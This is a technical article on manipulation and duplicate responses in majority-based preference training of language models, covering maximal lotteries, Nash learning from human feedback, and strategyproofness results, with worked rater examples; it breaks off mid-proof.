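# Manipulation and duplicate responses in pairwise-majority training of AI models

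## How pairwise majority comparisons become a training target

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further on human preferences. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two possible responses and says which is better, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. In much current work, another AI model does the rating instead. Raters disagree, so a developer needs a rule for turning conflicting judgements into one target. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, covers such rules. Here, the raters are the voters and the responses are the candidates.

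One group of training methods borrows from majority voting and aims for the response, or mix of responses, that a majority prefers in head-to-head comparisons. Because votes determine the target, two old questions about elections apply. One is whether a voter can get a better result by voting insincerely, and the other is whether someone can tilt the result by adding candidates that closely resemble an existing one.

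### Win rates, margins and cycles

For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, the win rate of response x over response y, written P(x over y), is the share of raters who prefer x to y. The majority margin expresses this comparison in votes, as the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If no rater is indifferent, the margin among n raters is n × (2P − 1), so a 60% win rate among five raters is a margin of one vote.

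Suppose five raters judge three responses, a, b and c. Two raters rank them a, b, c from best to worst. Two rank them b, c, a. The last ranks them c, a, b. Three of the five then prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. The margins form a table, in which each entry is the row's margin over the column:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
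| **b** | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| **c** | 1 | −3 | 0 |

A response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote is a Condorcet winner. There is none here because majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is a majority cycle. The cycle comes from combining the raters' rankings, since no single rater's ranking contains one. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. The definition doesn't specify what the rule does when there is a cycle.

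How much that gap matters depends on how often cycles occur. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner. They also report simulations with 15 voters and a preference distribution common in political science, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three candidates to 59% with fifty. A language model chooses among far more than fifty responses. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, accept that a single text will rarely beat every other possible text, so they use the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, that might be a collection of good summaries, none of which beats all the others.

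In practice, nobody fills in the whole table either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small sample of raters compares a small sample of responses to a small sample of prompts. A learned model has to estimate the rest.

### The maximal lottery

One way to deal with a cycle is to choose a probability distribution over responses, which voting theorists call a lottery. The lottery can be chosen using a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the majority margin of their response over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy in this symmetric zero-sum game, which means that no other distribution over responses beats it in expected majority margin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees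 that at least one maximal lottery exists. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it and call it the von Neumann winner.

The five-rater example takes three lines to solve. Let A, B and C be the probabilities of a, b and c. An opponent's mixed strategy only averages over single responses, so it is enough that the lottery does not lose to any single one:

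- Against a, the expected margin is C − B, so C must be at least B.
- Against b, it is A − 3C, so A must be at least 3C.
- Against c, it is 3B − A, so 3B must be at least A.

Together, these inequalities give 3B ≥ A ≥ 3C ≥ 3B, so A = 3B = 3C. The probabilities add up to one, so the lottery is 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for c. A model that matched this target exactly would give response a to the prompt three times in five. Equal weights would fail, because b would beat an equal mix by an expected two thirds of a vote.

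Response a gets a high probability, even though its only victory is by a single vote, because of the margin between b and c. Only c beats a, and c loses heavily to b, so an opponent who relies on c to beat a risks a heavy loss to b. In any three-way cycle, each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A rater who wants to raise a's probability can therefore do so by widening b's margin over c, in a comparison that doesn't involve a.

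Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd and every voter has a strict ranking. With an even number, there can be ties. If two voters disagree about two responses, for example, every mix of the two is maximal. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery puts all its weight on that response, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent.

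### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same idea into a way of training language models. Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, starts with a preference model. This is a model that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The language model under training is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. If two policies π and π′ each answer the same prompts, P(π over π′) is the average win rate of the first one's responses over the second one's. The objective is

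max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

The objective is to find the policy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent does best against it. Both players have the same options, so the best win rate a policy can guarantee is one half, and a policy that guarantees it is a Nash equilibrium strategy of the game.

For one prompt and a finite list of responses, this game has the same optimal strategies as the margin game. If no rater is indifferent, dividing a margin by the number of raters gives 2P − 1, and neither doubling every payoff nor subtracting a constant changes which strategies are optimal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the equivalence in a form that also covers indifferent raters. They count an indifferent rater as half a vote for each side, so the payoff becomes P(x over y) + ½ P(x tied with y). Let N be the table of shares who strictly prefer the row response and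 E the table of shares who are indifferent. Every rater prefers the row, prefers the column or is indifferent, so the margin per rater is 2N + E − 1, which is twice the payoff N + ½E, minus a constant.

The half votes for indifferent raters affect which responses count as optimal. Suppose two of ten raters prefer x to y and the other eight are indifferent. With half votes, the maximal lottery picks x with certainty. If the payoff counted only strict preferences, both x and y would earn zero against an opponent who plays x. Zero would be the worst case for each, so y would also count as optimal. Rating forms often force a choice, which hides indifference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds if indifferent raters pick either side with equal probability. They think this assumption is reasonable if the data collectors shuffle the order of the two responses, since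 some people tend to pick whichever they see first.

The equivalence is exact only for the plain objective. Versions used in practice add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, the reference policy. Linear programming can solve the game for a short list of responses, but no one can solve it directly when the responses are all possible texts. To train a language model, the training program instead repeatedly samples one response from the current policy and another from an opponent derived from the same model, uses the preference model to judge which is better, and shifts probability toward that response.

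Munos and colleagues argue that this target changes less abruptly than a reward-based one when the population of raters changes. In their example, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle. A slight change in group sizes moves the Nash mix slightly but switches the reward-based solution from one response to another. This advantage holds inside a cycle but not everywhere. With two responses and 1,001 raters, a 501 to 500 vote makes the maximal lottery put all its probability on the winning response, and if one rater in the majority switches, all of it moves to the other.

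### The contrast with reward models

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each response a single score and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their scores. One score per response yields a ranking, so a reward model cannot represent a cycle. It handles conflicting votes much like the Borda rule, which ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem that if the win rates of all pairs are known and each response can take any score, the best-fitting scores put the responses in exactly the Borda order. In the five-rater example, the average win rates are 50% for a, 60% for b and 40% for c, so the Borda rule picks b, which the maximal lottery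 chooses only one time in five. The Borda rule can also fail to pick a Condorcet winner; Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a case in which red wins although three of five people put blue first. Reward models match the Borda rule less closely when they share parameters across responses, as all real ones do, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that reward models linear in fixed features cannot implement it. Some developers also reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the scores, which moves the result towards the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each response wins.

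### Exact clones and near-duplicates

Exact clones are responses that every rater ranks with no other response between them, so they all have the same vote margin against any given outside response. If all five raters in the example place a new response b′ directly below b, then b′ loses to a by one vote and beats c by three, just as b does. All five still prefer b to b′, so raters need not be indifferent between clones. The definition depends only on rankings, so clones can be worded quite differently, and paraphrases are not always clones.

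Near-duplicates are responses that are almost clones. If one of the four raters who prefer b to c ranks c between b and b′, the margin of b′ over c drops from three votes to one, and b and b′ no longer meet the definition of clones. Halpern and colleagues measure the distance between responses and count a new response as an approximate clone if it is close enough to an old one. They expect language models to produce many of these, because sampled responses cluster around a few substantive answers and differ in phrasing, order or length. Exact copies are often easy to find and merge before training, but near-duplicates are harder to catch and are also the kind of duplicate that can change a maximal lottery.

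### Where someone can push

A rater who prefers x to y can falsely report preferring y. Each reversal moves a margin by two votes. Among the five raters above, that is enough to overturn the majority for a over b or the majority for c over a. Ten raters who coordinate can move a margin by up to twenty votes. Whether a rater gains from misreporting depends on how we define a preference between lotteries, which a ranking of responses does not determine.

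People can also manipulate training by influencing which comparisons are made. Whoever runs the data collection decides which pairs the raters see, and a rater may be able to skip some of them. Munos and colleagues claim that preference models have an advantage here. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the estimated win rate of x over y does not depend on how often that pair came up. A reward model's scores do depend on it, even then, because each score is implicitly relative to the other responses in the data. With limited data, however, a preference model's estimate for a pair is only as good as the comparisons of that pair and similar ones, so someone can still distort the estimate by keeping those comparisons scarce.

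Data suppliers can add responses, including similar variants of existing ones. This concern predates language models. Brandl and colleagues justify their requirements partly as a way to stop a central planner from "deliberately introducing similar variants of alternatives". In training, the supplier may be a contractor, another model or the model being trained, so variants can accumulate without anyone intending it.

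All of these ways to influence a majority-based target can also affect other targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard reward learning, too, can give people an incentive to report strategically when preferences differ across contexts or groups.

### Strategy and random error

A strategic rater chooses which preference to report based on its effect on the outcome, while a careless or tired rater just gets some comparisons wrong. Both produce incorrect labels, and nobody can tell them apart from a single comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry model treats observed preferences as noisy measurements of underlying strengths. Standard training therefore treats strategic reports, mistakes and honest disagreement between raters all as noise.

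Random errors and deliberate false reports affect a maximal lottery very differently. Suppose every rater gets every comparison wrong with the same probability e, below one half. Each expected margin then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 10%, the margins of 1, 3 and 1 in the example become 0.8, 2.4 and 0.8. Their proportions are unchanged, so the lottery is still 3/5, 1/5, 1/5. If raters err more often on harder pairs, the margins shrink unevenly and the weights shift, but no expected majority changes sides as long as all raters share the same error rate on a given pair and it stays below one half. Chance errors also average out as more data is collected. A false report aimed at one particular margin deliberately changes the proportions, and collecting more comparisons from the same rater does not average it out, because the rater keeps misreporting in the same direction.

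### Use in 2025 and 2026

Majority-based objectives are used mostly in research. In the original NLHF experiment on text summarisation, an AI judge preferred the best version of NLHF to an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a later review, cites that figure. Munos and colleagues, who ran the experiment, warned against taking it as evidence that NLHF is better, because the two systems relied on different learned models of preference and a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of each.

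Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report stronger results in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, and ran three rounds in which the model generated pairs of responses and learned from verdicts on them. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference system, rose from 16.0% to 42.6%. An earlier method of the same family reached 32.8%, and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model, reached 28.5%. The verdicts during training came from evaluation models, to avoid the cost of human labels. To steer this kind of training with false comparisons, someone would have to get them into the data used to train the evaluation model.

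*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* appeared in October 2026, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an empirical study of one such method, followed in November.

Anyone can run Nash-MD, the original algorithm of Munos and colleagues, with TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face with some three million downloads a month. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) divides the library into a stable core, which includes DPO and reward modelling, and an experimental layer whose interfaces may change at any time. The documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, lists the Nash-MD trainer as experimental. That label depends more on how much a trainer is used and how much work it takes to maintain than on its merit, and PPO, the algorithm of classic RLHF, is also listed as experimental.

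There is less evidence of use in commercial models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Tencent AI Lab wrote the NLHF and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization papers, and both report experiments but do not describe a released product trained this way. Companies may still use the method in training runs they do not publish.

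## When one rater gains by giving false comparisons

Two of the five raters in the running example truly rank the responses b, c, a, and the maximal lottery selects a, their worst response, with probability 3/5. Suppose one of them reports c, a, b instead. This report misstates the rater's preference between b and c and between b and a, but not between c and a. The margin of b over c falls from three votes to one, the margin of a over b rises from one to three, and the margin of c over a stays at one. By the rule for three-way cycles, the probability of a falls from 3/5 to 1/5, the probability of c rises from 1/5 to 3/5, and the probability of b stays at 1/5.

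The rater gains by misreporting. The chance of getting their favourite, b, stays at 1/5, but the chance of getting b or c rises from 2/5 to 4/5. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet every standard the rater might set (such as "at least as good as c") and more likely to meet at least one. Equivalently, it has higher expected utility for every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. The misreport shifts 2/5 of the probability from a to c, so expected utility rises by 2/5 × (u(c) − u(a)), which is positive for anyone who prefers c to a, however slightly.

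A single false comparison is enough for the rater to gain. If the rater falsely claims to prefer c to b and is honest about the other comparisons, all three margins become one vote and each response has a 1/3 chance of being chosen. The chance of b rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and the chance of b or c from 2/5 to 2/3, so the rater again gains under every utility function that fits their true ranking. If a is worth nothing to the rater, the single lie benefits the rater more than the double lie when c is worth less than half as much as b.

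The rater makes b more likely by voting against it. An honest vote for b over c helps a, because only c beats a. Voting theorists call a rule monotonic if moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. The five-rater profile comes from *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018). A longer journal version with the same title (2021) reports that every kind of maximal lottery rule violates monotonicity.

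A rater can also gain by lying about responses lower in their ranking. A poster by Stricker, *An Asymptotic Study of the Axiomatic Properties of Social Decision Schemes*, has an example in which each of three responses starts with probability 1/3. One rater, whose true ranking is a, c, b, reports a, b, c instead. This widens b's margin over c from one vote to three and raises the probability of a, the rater's favourite, from 1/3 to 3/5. The resulting reports are the five rankings of the running example, so one of those rankings could be a lie and nobody could tell from the table of margins.

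The other three raters in the example can also gain, but only if their utilities fall in the right range. The table gives the best single false comparison for each true ranking, with the rater's worst response assigned a utility of zero.

| True ranking | False comparison | New lottery | When the rater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (two raters) | c over b | 1/3 each | always |
| c, a, b (one rater) | a over c | a with certainty | a is worth more than 1/2 of c |
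| a, b, c (two raters) | b over a | b with certainty | b is worth more than 3/4 of a |

In the last two rows, the rater gives up on a favourite to secure the second choice. These calculations assume that the rater knows how everyone else votes, and a wrong guess can backfire. If both raters who rank the options b, c, a independently claim to prefer c to b, then c beats everything and b never appears. They would have done better to be honest if they value c less than a quarter as much as b.

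### The protection a Condorcet winner gives

All the gains described so far start from a cycle. When the honest reports produce a Condorcet winner, Brandl and colleagues prove that no single rater can gain by lying, even if the lie creates a cycle. They define a gain using the pairwise-comparison (PC) preference. If one response is drawn from each of two lotteries, the rater prefers the lottery more likely to have produced the better response. Every gain under stochastic dominance is also a PC gain, so the theorem rules out both. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, had already proved the result for lotteries that depend only on which response wins each comparison, building on a sketch by Rémi Peyre.

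Call the winner w. An honest rater already votes for any response they prefer to w, so lying cannot give that response more votes against w. The rater can take votes away from w only in comparisons with responses they like less. One rater can change a margin by at most two votes, so a response that lost to w by at least one vote can now beat it by at most one.

The lottery that results from the lie is maximal, so it must at least break even against every response, including w. The responses that the rater ranks above w still lose to w by at least one vote each, and those ranked below w beat w by at most one vote each. To break even, the lottery must put at least as much probability on the responses below w as on those above. A response drawn from it is therefore at least as likely to be worse than w, by the rater's own ranking, as to be better.

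This protects less than it seems to, because the PC comparison counts how often the rater does better and ignores by how much. Take three raters with these rankings:

- x, a, y
- a, x, y
- y, a, x

Response a beats x and y by one vote each, so it is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If the first rater reports the ranking x, y, a, then y beats a by one vote. Since a still beats x and x still beats y, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and each gets probability 1/3.

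In the PC sense, the first rater has neither gained nor lost, since the new draw is better than a with probability 1/3 and worse with probability 1/3. Whether the lie raises their expected utility depends on how much they value a. If x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, honesty yields u(a) and the lie yields (1 + u(a))/3, which is larger whenever u(a) is below one half. The lie raises expected utility from 0.30 to 0.43 for a rater who values a at 0.3, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.57 for one who values a at 0.7.

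Hoang calls PC preferences risk-neutral and expects real voters to be more cautious, which would make lying less attractive to them. That is plausible for elections, but a rater judging model responses may well consider a vague compromise answer nearly as useless as a wrong one, and so have good reason to gamble on getting the clear answer. PC preferences can also be cyclic over lotteries, so no utility function reproduces them in general.

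How safe the safe case is therefore depends on the standard of strategyproofness. Brandt and Lederer (2024) explain in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* that the demanding version counts a misreport as successful if it raises expected utility for even one utility function that fits the rater's ranking. The rater with the ranking x, a, y manipulates successfully by that standard. Under stochastic dominance, the lie does not count as successful because it raises the chance of getting x but lowers the chance of getting x or a.

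Either of two further conditions would close this gap. If the Condorcet winner beats every other response by more than two votes, no single rater can dislodge it, whatever the rater's utilities. The gap would also close if a developer could refuse any set of reports without a Condorcet winner, a restriction that Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) study in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*. A lie could then only replace w with a response that now beats it, and by the argument above, the liar must rank that response below w. A developer who collects comparisons for training cannot impose this restriction, because whether the reports contain a cycle depends on all of them together.

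### Profiles with no Condorcet winner

Brandl and colleagues also prove a partial converse. A weak Condorcet winner is a response that loses to no other, though it may tie. If no such response exists, and every possible ranking appears at least once among the raters, then at least one rater can gain by lying. This holds for every maximal lottery computed from the sizes of the margins.

The condition on rankings is very demanding. Leaving aside rankings with ties, the theorem needs at least one rater for each possible ranking, which means at least six raters for three responses, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. No preference dataset comes near that for ten responses to one prompt. The condition guarantees that some rater can gain by lying, but manipulation can happen without it. The running example has only five raters and three distinct rankings, and two of those raters gain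 by lying whatever their utilities are.

So the theorem leaves many cases open. With many responses and a realistic number of raters, there may be no Condorcet winner and no guarantee that a rater can or can't gain by giving false comparisons. Whether one can depends on which raters are in the pool.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write that NLHF makes the trained policy "resistant to adversarial preference comparisons". This is right in the sense that, with the win rates fixed, an opponent who can pick any response still cannot beat the equilibrium policy on average. But a dishonest rater changes the win rates before the equilibrium is computed, so the resulting policy is an equilibrium for the false win rates.

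### Counting votes or only majorities

In another variant of the maximal lottery, a response earns one point for beating another by any margin. The three responses in the five-rater example then form a cycle of equal wins, so each gets probability 1/3. Neither lie available to the raters who rank b, c, a changes which response wins any comparison, so neither affects these probabilities.

That makes the majorities-only lottery harder to manipulate, and Hoang shows that no other rule based only on who wins each comparison shares its protection of Condorcet winners. But raters can still manipulate it. Brandl and colleagues prove that, if raters can be indifferent, every maximal lottery rule, whatever weight it gives to large majorities, sometimes lets a rater gain under stochastic dominance by giving false comparisons, even with as few as three raters and three responses. In their example, one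 rater likes b best and is indifferent between a and c, and the other two rank the responses a, b, c and c, a, b. If all three report honestly, b has zero probability. If the indifferent rater claims to prefer c to a, the three responses form a cycle and b's probability rises to 1/3. The rater loses nothing by lying, because they don't care whether a or c is chosen.

The proof for all the variants with strict rankings uses four responses and three raters, who rank them a, d, c, b, then c, b, a, d, then b, d, a, c. The lottery gives 1/3 each to a, b and c. If the last rater falsely swaps their bottom two responses, c beats a, and the lottery becomes 1/3 each for b, c and d. The last rater gains because d, their second choice, has replaced a, their third. Every margin is a single vote before and after the lie, so the example works whether or not the rule takes margin sizes into account.

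Ignoring the sizes of the majorities also has a drawback. Brandl and colleagues describe 100 raters, of whom 49 rank c, a, b, another 48 rank a, b, c, and the last three rank b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so the majorities-only lottery gives b a probability of 1/3, although 97 of the 100 raters prefer a to b. The ordinary maximal lottery gives a 2%, b 4% and c 94%. They prove that the ordinary version is the only one that never picks a lottery when another would be better for some raters and worse for none under stochastic dominance. The others can, although the majorities-only version never did in their simulations.

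NLHF works with win rates, so its plain objective matches the ordinary version. A developer who wanted the version that counts only which answer wins a majority would have to round every estimated win rate to 0, ½ or 1 before solving the game. A small error in an estimate close to ½ would then reverse the result of that comparison.

### How often a rater can gain

The theorems show that manipulation is possible but not how often, so Brandl and colleagues estimated its frequency by simulation. They drew preferences from the impartial anonymous culture, a model based only on how many raters hold each ranking, with every possible set of counts equally likely. They used odd numbers of raters with strict rankings, so the lottery picks one response with certainty exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

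With 100,000 random profiles for each combination, a Condorcet winner existed this often:

| Responses | 5 raters | 51 raters | 501 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

They tested manipulation in smaller cases, with three to six responses and up to about thirty raters. For each combination, they drew 2,000 profiles and tried every possible false ranking for every type of rater in the profile. With the number of responses fixed, the share of profiles in which someone could gain under stochastic dominance quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner as the number of raters grew. Stricker had conjectured this in a poster, and the theorem about profiles with every ranking explains it, since a large pool of raters choosing among few responses probably contains every ranking. With five responses and many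 raters, someone can gain in about a quarter of profiles.

With five responses, the majorities-only lottery was open to manipulation far less often, and the frequency kept falling as the number of raters grew.

Both versions of the paper conclude that maximal lotteries are rarely manipulable, which is a fair summary for elections. Brandl and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because models of this kind are known to produce too few Condorcet winners. They also cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. The conclusion applies less well to language models. The manipulation runs stopped at six responses, and by 21 responses more than two thirds of the profiles had no Condorcet winner. The runs also left out gains that depend on the rater's utilities, like those of the x, a, y rater.

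The lotteries stayed small even with many responses. With 21 responses and 501 raters, the ordinary version spread its probability over 2.87 responses on average, and over five or more in 21.3% of profiles. The majorities-only version averaged 3.18. This makes manipulation easier, because the exact margins matter only among a few strong responses, so the rater needs to guess only the votes on those.

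### Condorcet winners among model responses

Liu and colleagues study the question directly for language models. They sampled the possible mixes of the six rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of mixes produce a cycle. Their model is in effect the one in the simulations above, with a very large pool of raters.

With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added. The proof assumes that each rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights, so better responses tend to come earlier. This is the Luce model, and equal weights make all rankings equally likely.

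A cycle alone doesn't make manipulation possible, because there can still be a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. The relevant chance is that of having no Condorcet winner, which they also bound. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. With five raters, the same increase cuts it to about 40% of what it was. With very many raters, it would fall almost in inverse proportion to the number of responses.

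The result holds even when one response is clearly better than the rest. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer it to any given rival. A majority of three independent raters will still prefer a given rival 2.8% of the time, so on average 28 out of 1,000 rivals will beat it. Liu and colleagues also show that the chance of a winner goes to zero even if somewhat less than half of the raters have arbitrary preferences.

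They welcome this because, without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy mixes several responses instead of collapsing onto one, which preserves minority preferences. But the same preference profiles lack the protection against strategic reporting described above, so a developer who wants the diversity also has to accept the incentive to lie.

These limits may not describe real responses well. The Luce model treats a rater's reactions to different responses as independent, apart from the weights, but someone who likes one concise summary of the French Revolution will probably like its paraphrases too. A thousand sampled responses may therefore contain only a handful of answers that raters judge separately, and Condorcet winners are common among so few answers. The limits also require the weights to stay within fixed bounds as the list grows, which rules out prompts where most of the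 added responses are plainly bad.

Some prompts are also safer because their responses differ along only one dimension, such as length. Hoang restates a classic theorem that covers this case. If every rater has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction, the median rater's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Cycles arise only when raters disagree along more than one dimension, such as length, tone and caution.

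*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for majority cycles in actual comparisons and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The candidates were language models, and the voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted as cyclic if any of the twenty possible groups of three metrics produced a cycle, which makes cycles easy to find. The result has little bearing on how people rank responses.

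*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) comes closer. It tests language models as judges of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, varies the order of presentation, and records every case in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. This measures the inconsistency of a single judge, which could be plain error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for such cycles. When a model makes the same comparisons repeatedly, its answers may come from a mix of several orderings. Asking one AI judge many times would then resemble polling a group of raters who disagree, and the combined verdicts could contain a majority cycle even though each ordering is consistent.

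None of this shows for what share of prompts a set of responses has a Condorcet winner among human raters. Measuring that would require many raters to compare every pair in the same set, but ordinary preference data has only a few labels per pair, often just one.

### One rater in a large pool

Counting manipulable profiles treats tiny and large gains alike. In the running example, if the pool grows to n raters with the three rankings in the same proportions, the margins become n/5, 3n/5 and n/5. A rater whose true ranking is b, c, a can then move 2/n of the probability from a to c by reporting c, a, b. That is 40 percentage points with five raters and 0.2 percentage points with 1,000. The rater gains by lying in both cases, so the simulations would count both profiles as manipulable, but few people would go to any trouble for the smaller gain.

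Larger jumps remain possible when one vote decides a majority. A rater who can turn a cycle into a victory for their second choice may move most of the probability at once, whatever the size of the pool. Such close comparisons become rare as the pool grows. If every rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, the margin is exactly one vote 62.5% of the time with five raters and about 5% of the time with 1,001. If each rater has a 55% chance of preferring one of them, a one-vote margin occurs about 0.03% of the time with 1,001 raters. Brandl and colleagues give the same reason for the good results of the majorities-only lottery, which a single rater can influence only by overturning a majority.

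When each pair has only one label, that label decides the comparison. Every margin is a single vote, so the ordinary lottery and the majorities-only lottery coincide. Suppose three different people label the three pairs among a, x and y, and their labels have a beating both x and y, and x beating y. The person who labelled a against y can lower a's probability from 1 to 1/3 by reversing that label.

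Sparse labels also weaken the protection that a Condorcet winner gives, even if every rater is honest. Suppose a response has ten rivals and 60% of all potential raters prefer it to each one, which makes it the Condorcet winner in the population. With one label per pair, each from a different rater, it wins all ten comparisons only 0.6% of the time, compared with about 80% with 101 labels per pair. If sampling error creates a cycle, a rater has the same opportunities to manipulate the result as with a cycle in the population's preferences.

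A preference model reduces this effect, because the honest labels on similar pairs counteract a false one. A rater's influence then depends roughly on their share of the relevant labels, and much less on the size of the whole workforce. Someone who supplies one label in a thousand on everyday questions has almost no effect on those questions. If the same person supplies a fifth of the labels on, say, medical questions in Welsh, they have about as much influence on those prompts as one rater among five.

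## Why no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof

The maximal lottery is one of many Condorcet-consistent rules, which differ in how they handle cycles. With four or more responses, none of these rules removes every incentive for raters to lie. Some can be called strategyproof only under a lenient definition that leaves out many lies that would benefit a rater.

### What randomisation permits

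Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that, with three or more responses, a deterministic strategyproof rule either always picks one particular rater's favourite or can never pick some of the responses. *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* (Lederer, 2023) reviews this theorem and the attempts to avoid its conclusion.

In 1977 Gibbard extended strategyproofness to rules that may return a lottery. He required an honest report to give the rater at least as much expected utility as any lie, for every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. One of his theorems describes such rules by two conditions that apply when a rater swaps two neighbouring responses. The response that moves up must not lose probability, and every response outside the swap must keep its probability. The maximal lottery breaks both conditions. In the running example, a rater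 who moved b below c made b more likely and also changed the probability of a.

Gibbard also proved that every strategyproof rule is equivalent to a random draw among simpler rules, each of which either depends on one rater's ranking alone or only ever chooses between two particular responses. With at least three responses, the rule must be a random dictatorship if it is also efficient, meaning that it never picks a response when every rater prefers the same other response to it. An efficient rule cannot include a simple rule limited to two responses, x and y, because when every rater puts a third response z first, that simple rule picks something everyone likes less than z. A simple rule that depends on one rater must always pick that rater's favourite, because it gives the same result whether or not the others agree with that rater, and when they all agree, only their shared favourite is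 efficient. The full rule therefore draws a rater at random and picks their favourite, and anonymity, the requirement to treat all raters alike, gives each rater the same chance of being drawn.

### Strong and weak strategyproofness

Papers use the term "SD-strategyproof", where SD stands for stochastic dominance, for two different requirements. The strong one is Gibbard's. The weak one only rules out lies that benefit the rater under every utility function that fits the rater's true ranking, so it permits the x, a, y rater's lie. Strategyproofness under PC preferences is implied by the strong requirement and implies the weak one.

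Under the strong standard, three raters and three responses are enough to rule out Condorcet-consistency. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) prove this with two profiles in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, and the example of the x, a, y rater can be turned into a similar proof. Suppose the raters report x, y, a, then a, x, y, then y, a, x, which forms a cycle. Any rule must give at least one response a positive probability; suppose it is x. If the first rater's true ranking is x, a, y, an honest report makes a the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule never chooses x. Misreporting x, y, a gives x a positive probability, which benefits a rater who values x far above the other two. Each response is one rater's reported favourite and the cycle is symmetric, so the same argument works if the rule gives a or y a positive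 probability instead.

A Condorcet-consistent rule can meet the weak standard. The Condorcet rule picks the Condorcet winner with certainty if one exists and otherwise picks every response with equal probability. Brandt and Lederer show that this rule and many related ones are weakly strategyproof for strict rankings.

### The impossibility under PC preferences

Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, settled the intermediate case; the journal version followed in 2023. With four or more responses and an odd number of at least five raters, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes lets a rater gain under PC preferences. The proof compares two profiles that differ only in the ranking of rater 2:

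| Rater | Profile P | Profile Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, c | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c | d, b, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| 4 | c, d, b, a | c, d, b, a |
| 5 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |

Neither P nor Q has a Condorcet winner, so Condorcet-consistency does not directly determine the lottery in either profile. But changing a single ranking often creates a Condorcet winner, and strategyproofness then restricts which lotteries the rule can choose in P and Q.

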